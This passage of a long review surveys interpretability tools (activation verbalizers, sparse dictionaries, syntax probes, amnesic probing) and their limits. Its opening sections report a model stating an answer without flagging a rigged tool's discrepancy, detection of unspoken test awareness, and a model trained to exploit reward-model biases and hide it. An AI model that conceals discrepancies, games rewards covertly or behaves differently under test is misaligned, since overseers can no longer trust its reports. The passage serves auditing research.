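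In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer itself, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take to mean that the model registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. In a similar scenario, Gurnee and colleagues saw *hiding* in the J-lens before the tool returned the wrong result. They trace it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so such a word in a reading may come from the instructions.

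The most ambitious use was to find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested when it didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged it if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.

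False alarms add up under this rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test for no reason, the rule would flag about 5% of responses. Differences between evaluations are therefore more informative than the 5% threshold. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond to these changes in the same way. The experiments show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they can't show that it is a belief.

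Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing benchmark on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, and the autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents with access to all of it. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they found the invented documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder didn't help.

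This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers extended the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they say the earlier version had undervalued. Second, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained traces of the invented documents. A description that names the biases may have drawn on those traces rather than on the activation. It would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the information was in the activation.

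### Could the descriptions be invented?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct. A postcode, similarly, identifies a street without describing it. The garbled runs show that this happens in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites another example from a closely related method by Chalnev. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

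Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of the verbalizer's specific claims about the text were false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes.

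In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) independently tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and got worse results. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, the rate rose as the reconstructions improved. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

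The same descriptions were still informative enough that another model, given only the description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even wrong details may help a reconstructor if they resemble the right ones. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description offered "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A claim with no support in the text also isn't always false. It could describe a plan to end the next line with *rabbit*, which wouldn't be in the text.

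The best way to check claims about plans and beliefs is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation at the end of a poem's first line and changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the original activation. About half the time, Opus 4.6 then ended the next line with *mouse* or *house*. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence because the edit didn't contain the answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

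A verbalizer might also get its facts from what it learned in training, as in the auditing benchmark. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues that found this can happen. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the activation still matters a lot. The researchers added and subtracted activations to form analogies such as king − man + woman, and gave the verbalizer the result. Across four open models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target word, which is *queen* in this example. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the third word alone never produced the target. The descriptions also almost never mentioned the subtracted word, here *man*. A verbalizer that only free-associated from the concepts involved would have no reason to leave that word out.

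Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or a writer's native language. It almost always did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This could mean the activations contain information the model can't normally express, or that some of the conclusions come from the verbalizer, which has had extra training. Mossing also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent test. Bazzani and Mossing also found that training past the first 100 steps improved the reconstructions but made some results worse, including those for the period of a book, so better reconstruction doesn't reliably indicate a more useful description.

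### Topics, intentions and grammar

The J-lens shows grammatical terms mainly when the task requires them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but *adjective* appeared nowhere in the readings. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They found the same pattern with the word *past* for the past tense.

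Removing the strongest J-lens vectors also barely changed the model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, the entries outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and other low-level matters. Anthropic's summary lists "using correct grammar" among the things that don't involve the J-space. A researcher who relied on the J-lens alone would miss most of the grammar that probes can recover.

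Natural language autoencoders produce remarks about grammar, such as that a name is incomplete or that a certain kind of phrase should follow. But the verbalizer learned to write this way from Claude's warm-start summaries, and the prompt for those summaries explicitly suggested mentioning "syntactic/structural constraints". Lek and colleagues included tense, number and pronoun form among their 12 classification tasks. Their overall accuracy of 79–86% for the released autoencoders combines these with topic, sentiment and other properties, and a label such as "plural" describes much less grammatical structure than a dependency tree does.

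Lek and colleagues also compared descriptions of closely matched sentences, such as *Alice lent Bob a book* and *Bob lent Alice a book*, which differ only in who did what. The same design could compare *The keys to the cabinet* with *The key to the cabinets* and ask a reader of the descriptions which noun the verb should agree with. The researcher would first have to remove any quotations, because verbalizers sometimes copy phrases from the text, and a reader who sees *The keys to the cabinet* can work out the grammar from the quotation alone.

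## The view that the tools recover only fragments

Sceptics accept that probes, dictionaries, neurons and written descriptions all identify something in a model, but doubt that these findings together explain the model. Their reasons differ, and better tools could address only some of them.

### What a dictionary leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained, and attribution graphs leave a similar remainder in error nodes that nobody can label. How much this matters depends on what is missing. In the earlier example with four entries, the rebuilt activation missed the original by (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The two 0.5s come from the sparsity penalty and are fairly harmless, since they lie along directions already in the description. The 0.3 is a faint trace of tennis, which is missing from the description. A researcher could test whether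 a real model's errors contain such traces by training probes on the error alone and checking whether they recover properties that the active entries don't reveal.

More often, researchers run the model on the rebuilt activations and measure how much its loss rises. A common score, "loss recovered", compares this rise with the rise from deleting the activations altogether. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 10 with the activations deleted and 2.4 with the rebuilt ones, the dictionary has recovered 7.6 of a possible 8, or 95%.

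Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such scores misrepresent the scale of the damage. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model needs far more training to improve when its loss is already low. If each reduction of 0.2 took ten times as much computation, a model with a loss of 2.4 would be about as good as one trained with a hundredth of the original's computation, despite the score of 95%. Bushnaq thinks a dictionary could capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit.

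Chris Olah raised a related worry in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) about concepts too rare for a dictionary to recover. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary recovered, or more than a billion. He calls the missing features "dark matter", by analogy with matter that nobody can observe directly but that has observable effects.

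Others now use the phrase for reconstruction error in general. Olah was speculating about rare features, which he considered less important because they are uncommon, and he left open whether a much more efficient kind of dictionary could find them. His remark is also quoted without this context. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on Cammarata's claims from October 2026, quotes it as a sign that senior researchers doubt whether anyone can fully explain neural networks.

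His estimate depends on every coffee shop having its own direction. Lewis Smith (2024) questions that assumption in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary might learn nine entries, one for each combination, although the model has only six directions. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, it might learn 10,000 entries for a model with 200 directions. Much of the dark matter could therefore be combinations of features that researchers have already found.

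Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, also repeats an argument from Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, that a large enough dictionary could give every activation in its training data a separate entry. This would reduce the reconstruction error on that data to zero without helping anyone understand the model better. So although the error is a fault of today's dictionaries, removing it wouldn't by itself give a useful account of the model. Reading neurons directly avoids the errors of a second network, but researchers who ignore weak activations also leave out information.

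### Who chased whom

*The dog chased the cat* and *The cat chased the dog* contain the same concepts. A tool that lists only "dog", "cat" and "chasing" would describe them identically, even if the list were accurate. The tool could list "dog as subject" and "dog as object" separately, but every noun would then need an entry for every grammatical role, and nothing would connect the two dog entries.

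In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that models use a more systematic code, the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It separates fillers, such as "dog", from roles, such as "subject", and represents each as a list of numbers. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a grid of products. It then adds together the grids for all the pairs in a sentence.

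The example sets dog = (1, 2), cat = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1), and leaves out the verb. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of a grid.

| | *The dog chased the cat* | *The cat chased the dog* |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers added without roles | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Subject grid | (1, 0) / (2, 0) | (3, 0) / (1, 0) |
| Object grid | (3, 3) / (1, 1) | (1, 1) / (2, 2) |
| Sum of the two grids | (4, 3) / (3, 1) | (4, 1) / (3, 2) |
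| First column minus second | (1, 2) = dog | (3, 1) = cat |
| Second column | (3, 1) = cat | (1, 2) = dog |

Simple addition gives the same result for both sentences, but their grids differ. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the subject, and the second column alone gives the object, whichever words fill those roles. Both operations are linear, so a later layer or a probe could carry them out in one step.

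A real activation is a list rather than a grid, so Zhang and McCoy add a learned matrix W and a constant b:

h ≈ W · (f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + … + f_n ⊗ r_n) + b

Here f_i is a filler, r_i is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication above, with the resulting grid laid out as a list. They made 29,645 sentences such as *the actor will see the chef* from 77 occupations and five verbs. For each sentence, an encoder received only the three word-role pairs and learned to reproduce the model's last-layer activation at the full stop. On new sentences, the encoder accounted for 71% of the variance in these activations in Qwen3-8B, 64% in OLMo-2-13B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B, and at least 90% in three models that turn sentences into vectors for uses such as search.

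A good fit doesn't by itself show that the models bind words to roles. The encoder had 256 numbers for each word in the language models and only 82 words to represent, so it had room to store every word-role pair as an unrelated vector. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and McCoy removed from the training data every sentence with any of seven nouns as its subject or any of seven others as its object, then tested the encoder on the removed sentences. It accounted for 95% of the variance on average, compared with 97% for combinations it had seen. If the pairs were unrelated, training on *professor* as an object would not have helped with *professor* as a subject. However, for sentences, they ran this experiment only with the three search models, and some of the success may come from what a word contributes regardless of its role.

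They also tested whether the language models use this information. In the text *the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the*, they replaced *actor* with *linguist* inside the model, using the encoder to calculate the change. The effects were almost identical to those of ordinary activation patching, with correlations of at least 0.9998 across layers and positions. This is good evidence that the encoder captures what matters for the answer. But the edit is the difference between two vectors, and it would work just as well if "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" were separate units with nothing in common.

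The encoder's "subject" could just as well mean "first noun", because the subject is always the second word in these sentences. Mixing in passive sentences, such as *the chef will be seen by the actor*, would distinguish the two. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work. In *The dog that chased the cat slept*, a whole clause describes the dog, so the code would have to bind one structure inside another.

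The objection applies to any tool that returns a bare list of concepts, but some tools return more. A structural probe returns links between words, and a natural language autoencoder can write a sentence about who did what. Zhang and McCoy built a sparse autoencoder from their encoder, with an entry for each word-role pair, and it rebuilt the activations nearly as well as sparse autoencoders they trained in the usual way. However, they had to supply the roles themselves, and nobody has a complete list of the roles a model might use in ordinary text.

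### Why attention moved the information

Describing a slice of a model's activations shows what information is present at a position but not how it got there. Attribution graphs can trace where the information came from, but they hold the attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why each attention head attends to one word rather than another.

In very small models, researchers can study this choice directly. For a model with one attention layer and no neurons, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes each attention head with two tables that ignore word positions. The QK circuit gives the score with which any token attends to any other, and the OV circuit gives the effect on the output of attending fully to a token. Together they show, for example, that an earlier *neither* makes *nor* more likely when the current word is *hot*. With Qwen3's vocabulary, each table would have 23 billion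 cells, so a researcher could read only a selection.

Even in models of one to four layers, Anthropic found about 25% to 75% of the selected patterns interpretable in its best runs, and it also found many cases of simple copying. Small details of how the models were trained changed the results. The researchers advise suspicion when fewer than about 10% of the patterns make sense, because the reader may be interpreting "mirages".

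These tables don't work for a deep layer of Qwen3-32B, because the vector at each position has already taken in information from the words before it. One could instead describe the two positions by their active features. If the features at the position doing the attending have strengths f_i, and those at the earlier position have strengths g_j, then, leaving aside word order and rescaling,

attention score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of f_i · g_j · s(i, j)

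where s(i, j) is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. For *A report about the Impressionists*, a large s might connect "noun inside a phrase" at *Impressionists* with "singular noun before a phrase" at *report*. But 300 active features at each position would give 90,000 terms for a single score, and any reconstruction error at either position would add more.

A word's score doesn't fully explain its attention weight either, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the other words too. If *report* scores 2 and the only other word scores 1, *report* gets 73% of the attention. If a third word also scores 2, that share falls to 42%, although the score for *report* hasn't changed. Explaining why a head attended to one word therefore also requires explaining why it didn't attend more to the others.

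These difficulties are practical, since the formula is valid for any features that accurately describe both positions. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of Goodfire, expects researchers to need several tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. For attention, he favours parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. Goodfire develops such methods, and his forecast would need to be supported by successful explanations of attention in large models.

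### What follows from finding nothing

Suppose an auditor has a well-tested entry for deception, and it stays inactive while a model answers. Whether this shows that the answer is honest depends on the entry's *sensitivity*, Anthropic's term for the probability that an entry is active when its concept is present. Tests of an entry's label mostly don't measure sensitivity.

An inactive entry is stronger evidence that an answer is honest when the entry is active on a larger share of deceptive answers. Suppose 10% of answers are deceptive and the entry is wrongly active on 1% of honest ones. If it is active on 60% of deceptive answers, finding it inactive lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 4%. If it is active on 99% of them, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

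Sensitivity is hard to measure because someone must first collect texts that contain the concept. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of several concepts to 160,000 short passages, totaling about 20 million tokens. That wasn't enough text to measure the Golden Gate Bridge entry. For three more common concepts, the entries didn't match the concepts perfectly. Sometimes several entries together seemed to cover a broad topic, but it was unclear whether this accounted for all the gaps. A model's attempts to deceive its users could be rarer than mentions of the bridge, and people would disagree more often about what counts as deception.

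Neel Nanda worries that units that look harmless separately, such as his example of neurons for pointed objects and for socks, could be dangerous together, Hindustan Times reported. Better sensitivity for each unit still wouldn't resolve this worry. The neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, so nobody could inspect every pair, let alone larger groups.

One reply is that a combination matters only if something later in the model responds to it. Researchers could follow the connections from two neurons to find later neurons that both drive, much as Tigges and colleagues do when they group a neuron's activations into modes. That would leave far fewer combinations to check. But they would have to run the model on a text that activates both neurons, and a plan that depends on rare circumstances might not show up in any test.

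This last problem affects every tool that works on activations, because a text that nobody runs through the model produces no activations to examine. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Even an incomplete tool can provide good evidence that a model represents something worrying, since one convincing case is enough. But to guarantee that the model doesn't represent it, a researcher would need to know that the tool finds every way the model could represent it.

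### Computation that may not consist of features

Smith challenges an assumption behind the arguments so far, that there are features to find even if the tools miss many of them. He accepts that models represent many things as directions, but he distinguishes this from the strong feature hypothesis, that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Many researchers also assume that a person can understand each direction in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model. Smith thinks researchers have come to take this for granted because dictionaries have succeeded on examples like the Golden Gate Bridge.

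Some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model contained a unit like this, a researcher who looked only at the texts on which it was active would struggle to label it. Smith met a similar problem when he studied relative clauses in Pythia, a family of small models. Several dictionary entries seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural, but in the texts where they were most active, many seemed to represent something narrower. A researcher who labelled them from those texts would have missed their role in the grammar.

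Smith's broader argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a formula in a spreadsheet does. It represents the rule tacitly if it behaves in line with the rule but has no such part. Smith's example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. If it chooses one move over another after searching 200 moves ahead, the choice depends on the whole search, and the program may not store the reason in any single place.

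He also argues that explicit representations can't explain everything. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but something still has to use it to choose a move. If that something relies on another representation, then something has to use that one too, and the chain has to end in a process that works without a further representation. Likewise, finding an entry for Arabic doesn't explain how a model recognises Arabic, which might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that it should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong". He now thinks this regress was probably always fatal to versions in which every feature has a meaning that people can understand.

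Defenders of dictionaries can reply, in part, that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so tracing a feature back through earlier features eventually ends at the tokens. But the explanation then lies as much in the connections as in the features, which is close to what Smith recommends. He suggests that circuits may come first and that features may sometimes be their by-products. Cammarata's view, as thezvi quotes it, that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks" also puts mechanisms first, though a neuron that works like a loop counter would be as hard to label as a dictionary entry.

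AlphaZero is also an imperfect comparison. Its search is a separate program that repeatedly calls the neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The comparison is closer for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The reasons for its answer may be spread over the whole text, so no single part has to contain them all.

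A reader of the essay asked whether any experiment could show if the strong hypothesis is false, or true but with features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the model of independent directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. He cited work by Engels and colleagues on features that take up more than one dimension.

In *Circuits Updates*, Olah responds to the same work by revising the definition. He now requires only that features combine by addition and that a feature gets stronger by scaling, so a feature need not be a single direction. The days of the week could form a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and most existing methods would need little change. If representations broke the rules of addition and scaling, he writes, researchers would be "back to the drawing board". The new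 definition is easier to defend but weaker than the hypothesis Smith attacks, since it doesn't require the features to be understandable or to cover the whole computation.

Researchers could deal with the loop counter by labelling units according to what they do in the computation. Tacit representation is a problem for any method that lists what a model represents, however accurate the list, but it is less of a problem for tests of which parts a model uses. Ablation could show that a group of heads and neurons lets a model make verbs agree with their subjects, even if no unit in the group represents the rule.

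The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is more pessimistic than Smith. In an October 2024 talk organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Xataka quotes in Spanish translation, he said that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might get some interesting clues. He doesn't explain those reasons in the quoted passage, so it is unclear whether they resemble Smith's argument. He hoped to have AI reach its answers by a process that people could break down into interpretable parts. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed changing the training objective so that AI systems become honest, which he thinks would also make them safe.

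## Whether the model uses the grammar that can be read out of it

Researchers generally agree that probes can recover grammatical information from a model's activations. They disagree about how much of that information comes from the probe's own training, and about whether the model uses the rest.

### When the probe does the learning

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a second task, with meaningless answers, to measure how much a probe learns by itself. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe chooses among 45 labels for each word. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of these 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. *Report*, for example, might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task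 minus its accuracy on the control task.

They also made a control task for dependency links, in which each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
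| Dependency links | Bilinear (one learned matrix) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by more than 21, so nearly all of the extra capacity goes into memorising. On dependency links, the larger probe did slightly better with the invented answers than with the real ones. ELMo may still represent those links, but the probe's score of 92.3% is poor evidence that it does.

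Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. The linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

The control task also has a weakness, because a high score on it may not be due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this possibility about a new kind of probe, which scored 74% on a part-of-speech control task even though other checks had suggested it was highly selective. A control label depends only on the word's identity, so activations that make words easy to identify also make the control task easy.

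A control also has to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use, which isn't always memorising words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predicted whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising an activation's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels within each position, and all 50 probes at the main layers did better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

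### Taking the information away

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words.

Researchers first train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the model's activations, and then remove the directions it relies on. If an activation vector is (2, 3) and the classifier uses the direction (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 3). A new classifier may still find traces of the property, so they repeat the process until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The model then predicts words from the altered activations. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions, since any large deletion would do some harm.

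They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
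| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly pass the test, because removing them damages BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions does. Phrase boundaries fail because BERT predicts words just as well without them, even though a probe can recover the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information only in earlier layers. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage caused by removing the property.

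The result for dependency links is hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that information about these links matters for predicting words, but they had to remove 738 of 768 directions to eliminate it, and removing the same number of random directions was nearly as destructive. When they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered to 93% for detailed parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency links, so the procedure had also removed other information.

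In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about the types of dependency link lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess, but the test provides no evidence either way about dependency links.

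### Better probe scores and better grammar

If models write grammatically because of the structure that probes recover, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this prediction on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including the structural probe, and compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

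None of the three probes was a statistically significant predictor of overall accuracy. For the structural probe, recovering 10 percentage points more of the links was associated with a gain of only 1.3 points on BLiMP, and differences in probe score accounted for about 5% of the variation between models. When Agarwal and colleagues tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately, two of the probes predicted accuracy on one of them, the agreement of words like *herself* with the noun they refer to. But a control probe, trained to recover similarities between words without regard to grammar, also predicted accuracy on one grammatical task, so a single correlation among so many could be a coincidence.

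The same study also tested single links between words. If a model picks the right verb after *The keys to the cabinet*, the probe should link that verb to *keys*. On three of four difficult test sets, success at picking the verb went with success at finding the link only 40–60% of the time in most models.

These results count against using a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they are weaker evidence that models ignore the recovered structure. With only 32 models, a modest relationship could easily miss statistical significance, and all of the models might recover trees well enough that further improvement would make no difference. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change any activations, so they couldn't directly test whether the models use this structure.

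### Who leaves when John promised Mary to leave

The person leaving is John in *John promised Mary to leave* and Mary in *John told Mary to leave*. Linguists call the first sentence subject control and the second object control. A model that always chose the noun nearest to *leave* would get the second sentence right and the first wrong.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used this contrast to separate what a model represents from what it says. They wrote 48 sentences, with eight of each type in English, Chinese and German, and ran them through seven models. For every sentence they measured three kinds of access to the same choice between two nouns:

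- The model's behaviour. In one format it answers *Who is understood to leave early?*, and in the other it chooses between the paraphrases *John is understood to leave early* and *Mary is understood to leave early*.
- A readout with the logit lens at each layer.
- A linear probe on the activations at the two nouns, at the second verb (*leave*), or at some combination of them.

| Model | Behaviour, average of both formats | Best readout | Best probe |
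|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

"Instruct" marks a model further trained to follow instructions. No model answers more accurately than its best readout, and no readout is more accurate than the best probe. On subject-control paraphrases, the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, chose correctly in 14 of 24 cases (58.3%), while a probe on its activations was right every time. On object-control paraphrases, the model itself reached 95.8%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents who will leave but defaults to the nearest noun when it answers.

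That conclusion depends on how the model is questioned. In a further test, Lu and colleagues presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results. Qwen3-14B Instruct then got 93.8% or 95.8% of the subject-control sentences right, depending on the scoring method, which is about five points below the probe. They argue that the order of the options doesn't explain the gap, but they cite only the results for the 0.6B model, which did stay low. For the 14B model, the two orders gave similar results, so the format of the question probably mattered more than the order. The model can evidently use the information when it answers some questions, so the 58.3% doesn't reflect a general failure.

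The way the scores were selected also makes the ordering of the three measures less surprising. The readout score is the best over all layers, and the probe score is the best over all layers and five choices of input, but the behaviour score isn't selected from multiple attempts. The 14B model has 40 layers, which makes about 200 probes. If 200 independent probes were at chance on 48 sentences, the best of them would typically get about 70% right. Probes on neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real inflation should be smaller, but scores like the 60.4% for Gemma-4 E4B could be luck. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals 23 to 42 percentage points wide, and many of the sentences are translations of each other.

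A probe could succeed on these sentences just by recognising the verb, without representing any link between *John* and *leave*, because one answer is right for every verb like *promise* and the other for every verb like *tell*. Lu and colleagues tested this by training probes on some verbs and testing them on others. The 0.6B Instruct model had shown the largest gap in the study, with the probe scoring 90% on subject control while the model answered only 25% of those questions correctly. On new verbs the probe's score fell to 47%, so it seems to have been recognising particular verbs. Only the 14B model passed. Its best probe for this test fell from 98.6% to 97.2%, and the one that had scored 100% fell to 88.9%.

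So the 14B model appears to represent what verbs like *promise* have in common, even across languages. This is a grammatical generalisation, but it does not show that the model represents who leaves, because a probe that detected only the type of verb would pass the same test.

Lu and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, but this corrected no wrong answers at any strength they tried, as one would expect if the direction mainly represented particular verbs. Patching, in which they replaced the activations at both nouns and the second verb with those from another sentence of the same type and language, had more effect. In the same model, it corrected wrong answers 37 percentage points more often when the activations came from a sentence the model had answered correctly than when they came from one it had answered incorrectly. The effect was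 strongest ten layers after the layer where the probe had worked best. The 14B model showed the same delay and a smaller effect of 19 points, but in two models without instruction training, the best layers for patching and probing were close together.

The patches show that something at those positions affects the answer, but because they copy whole slices, they don't show that it is the grammatical relation. They also show that the layer where a probe performs best may be the wrong place to intervene.

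### Following number from the subject to the verb

The best evidence that the model uses this grammar comes from subject-verb agreement, where the right answer depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers look for the parts of the model that affect which verb form it chooses, rather than starting from a probe.

Some of this work built circuits from sparse autoencoder entries. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Marks and colleagues, first released in 2024, that found agreement circuits with fewer than 250 nodes in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. It also cites Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who in 2024 identified an attention head in Gemma 2B that carries number to the verb in both English and Spanish. A head that works in both languages is unlikely to depend on a memorised list of English word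 pairs. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues are about as small but leave out the attention heads.

Yao and colleagues studied neurons and attention heads together in Pythia-1B. They gave the model pairs such as *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet* and compared the probabilities of *is* and *are*. Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for number, and seem to detect plural nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries the signal to the last word before the verb. There, the other eight neurons adjust the verbs' scores, though some shift them towards the wrong verb.

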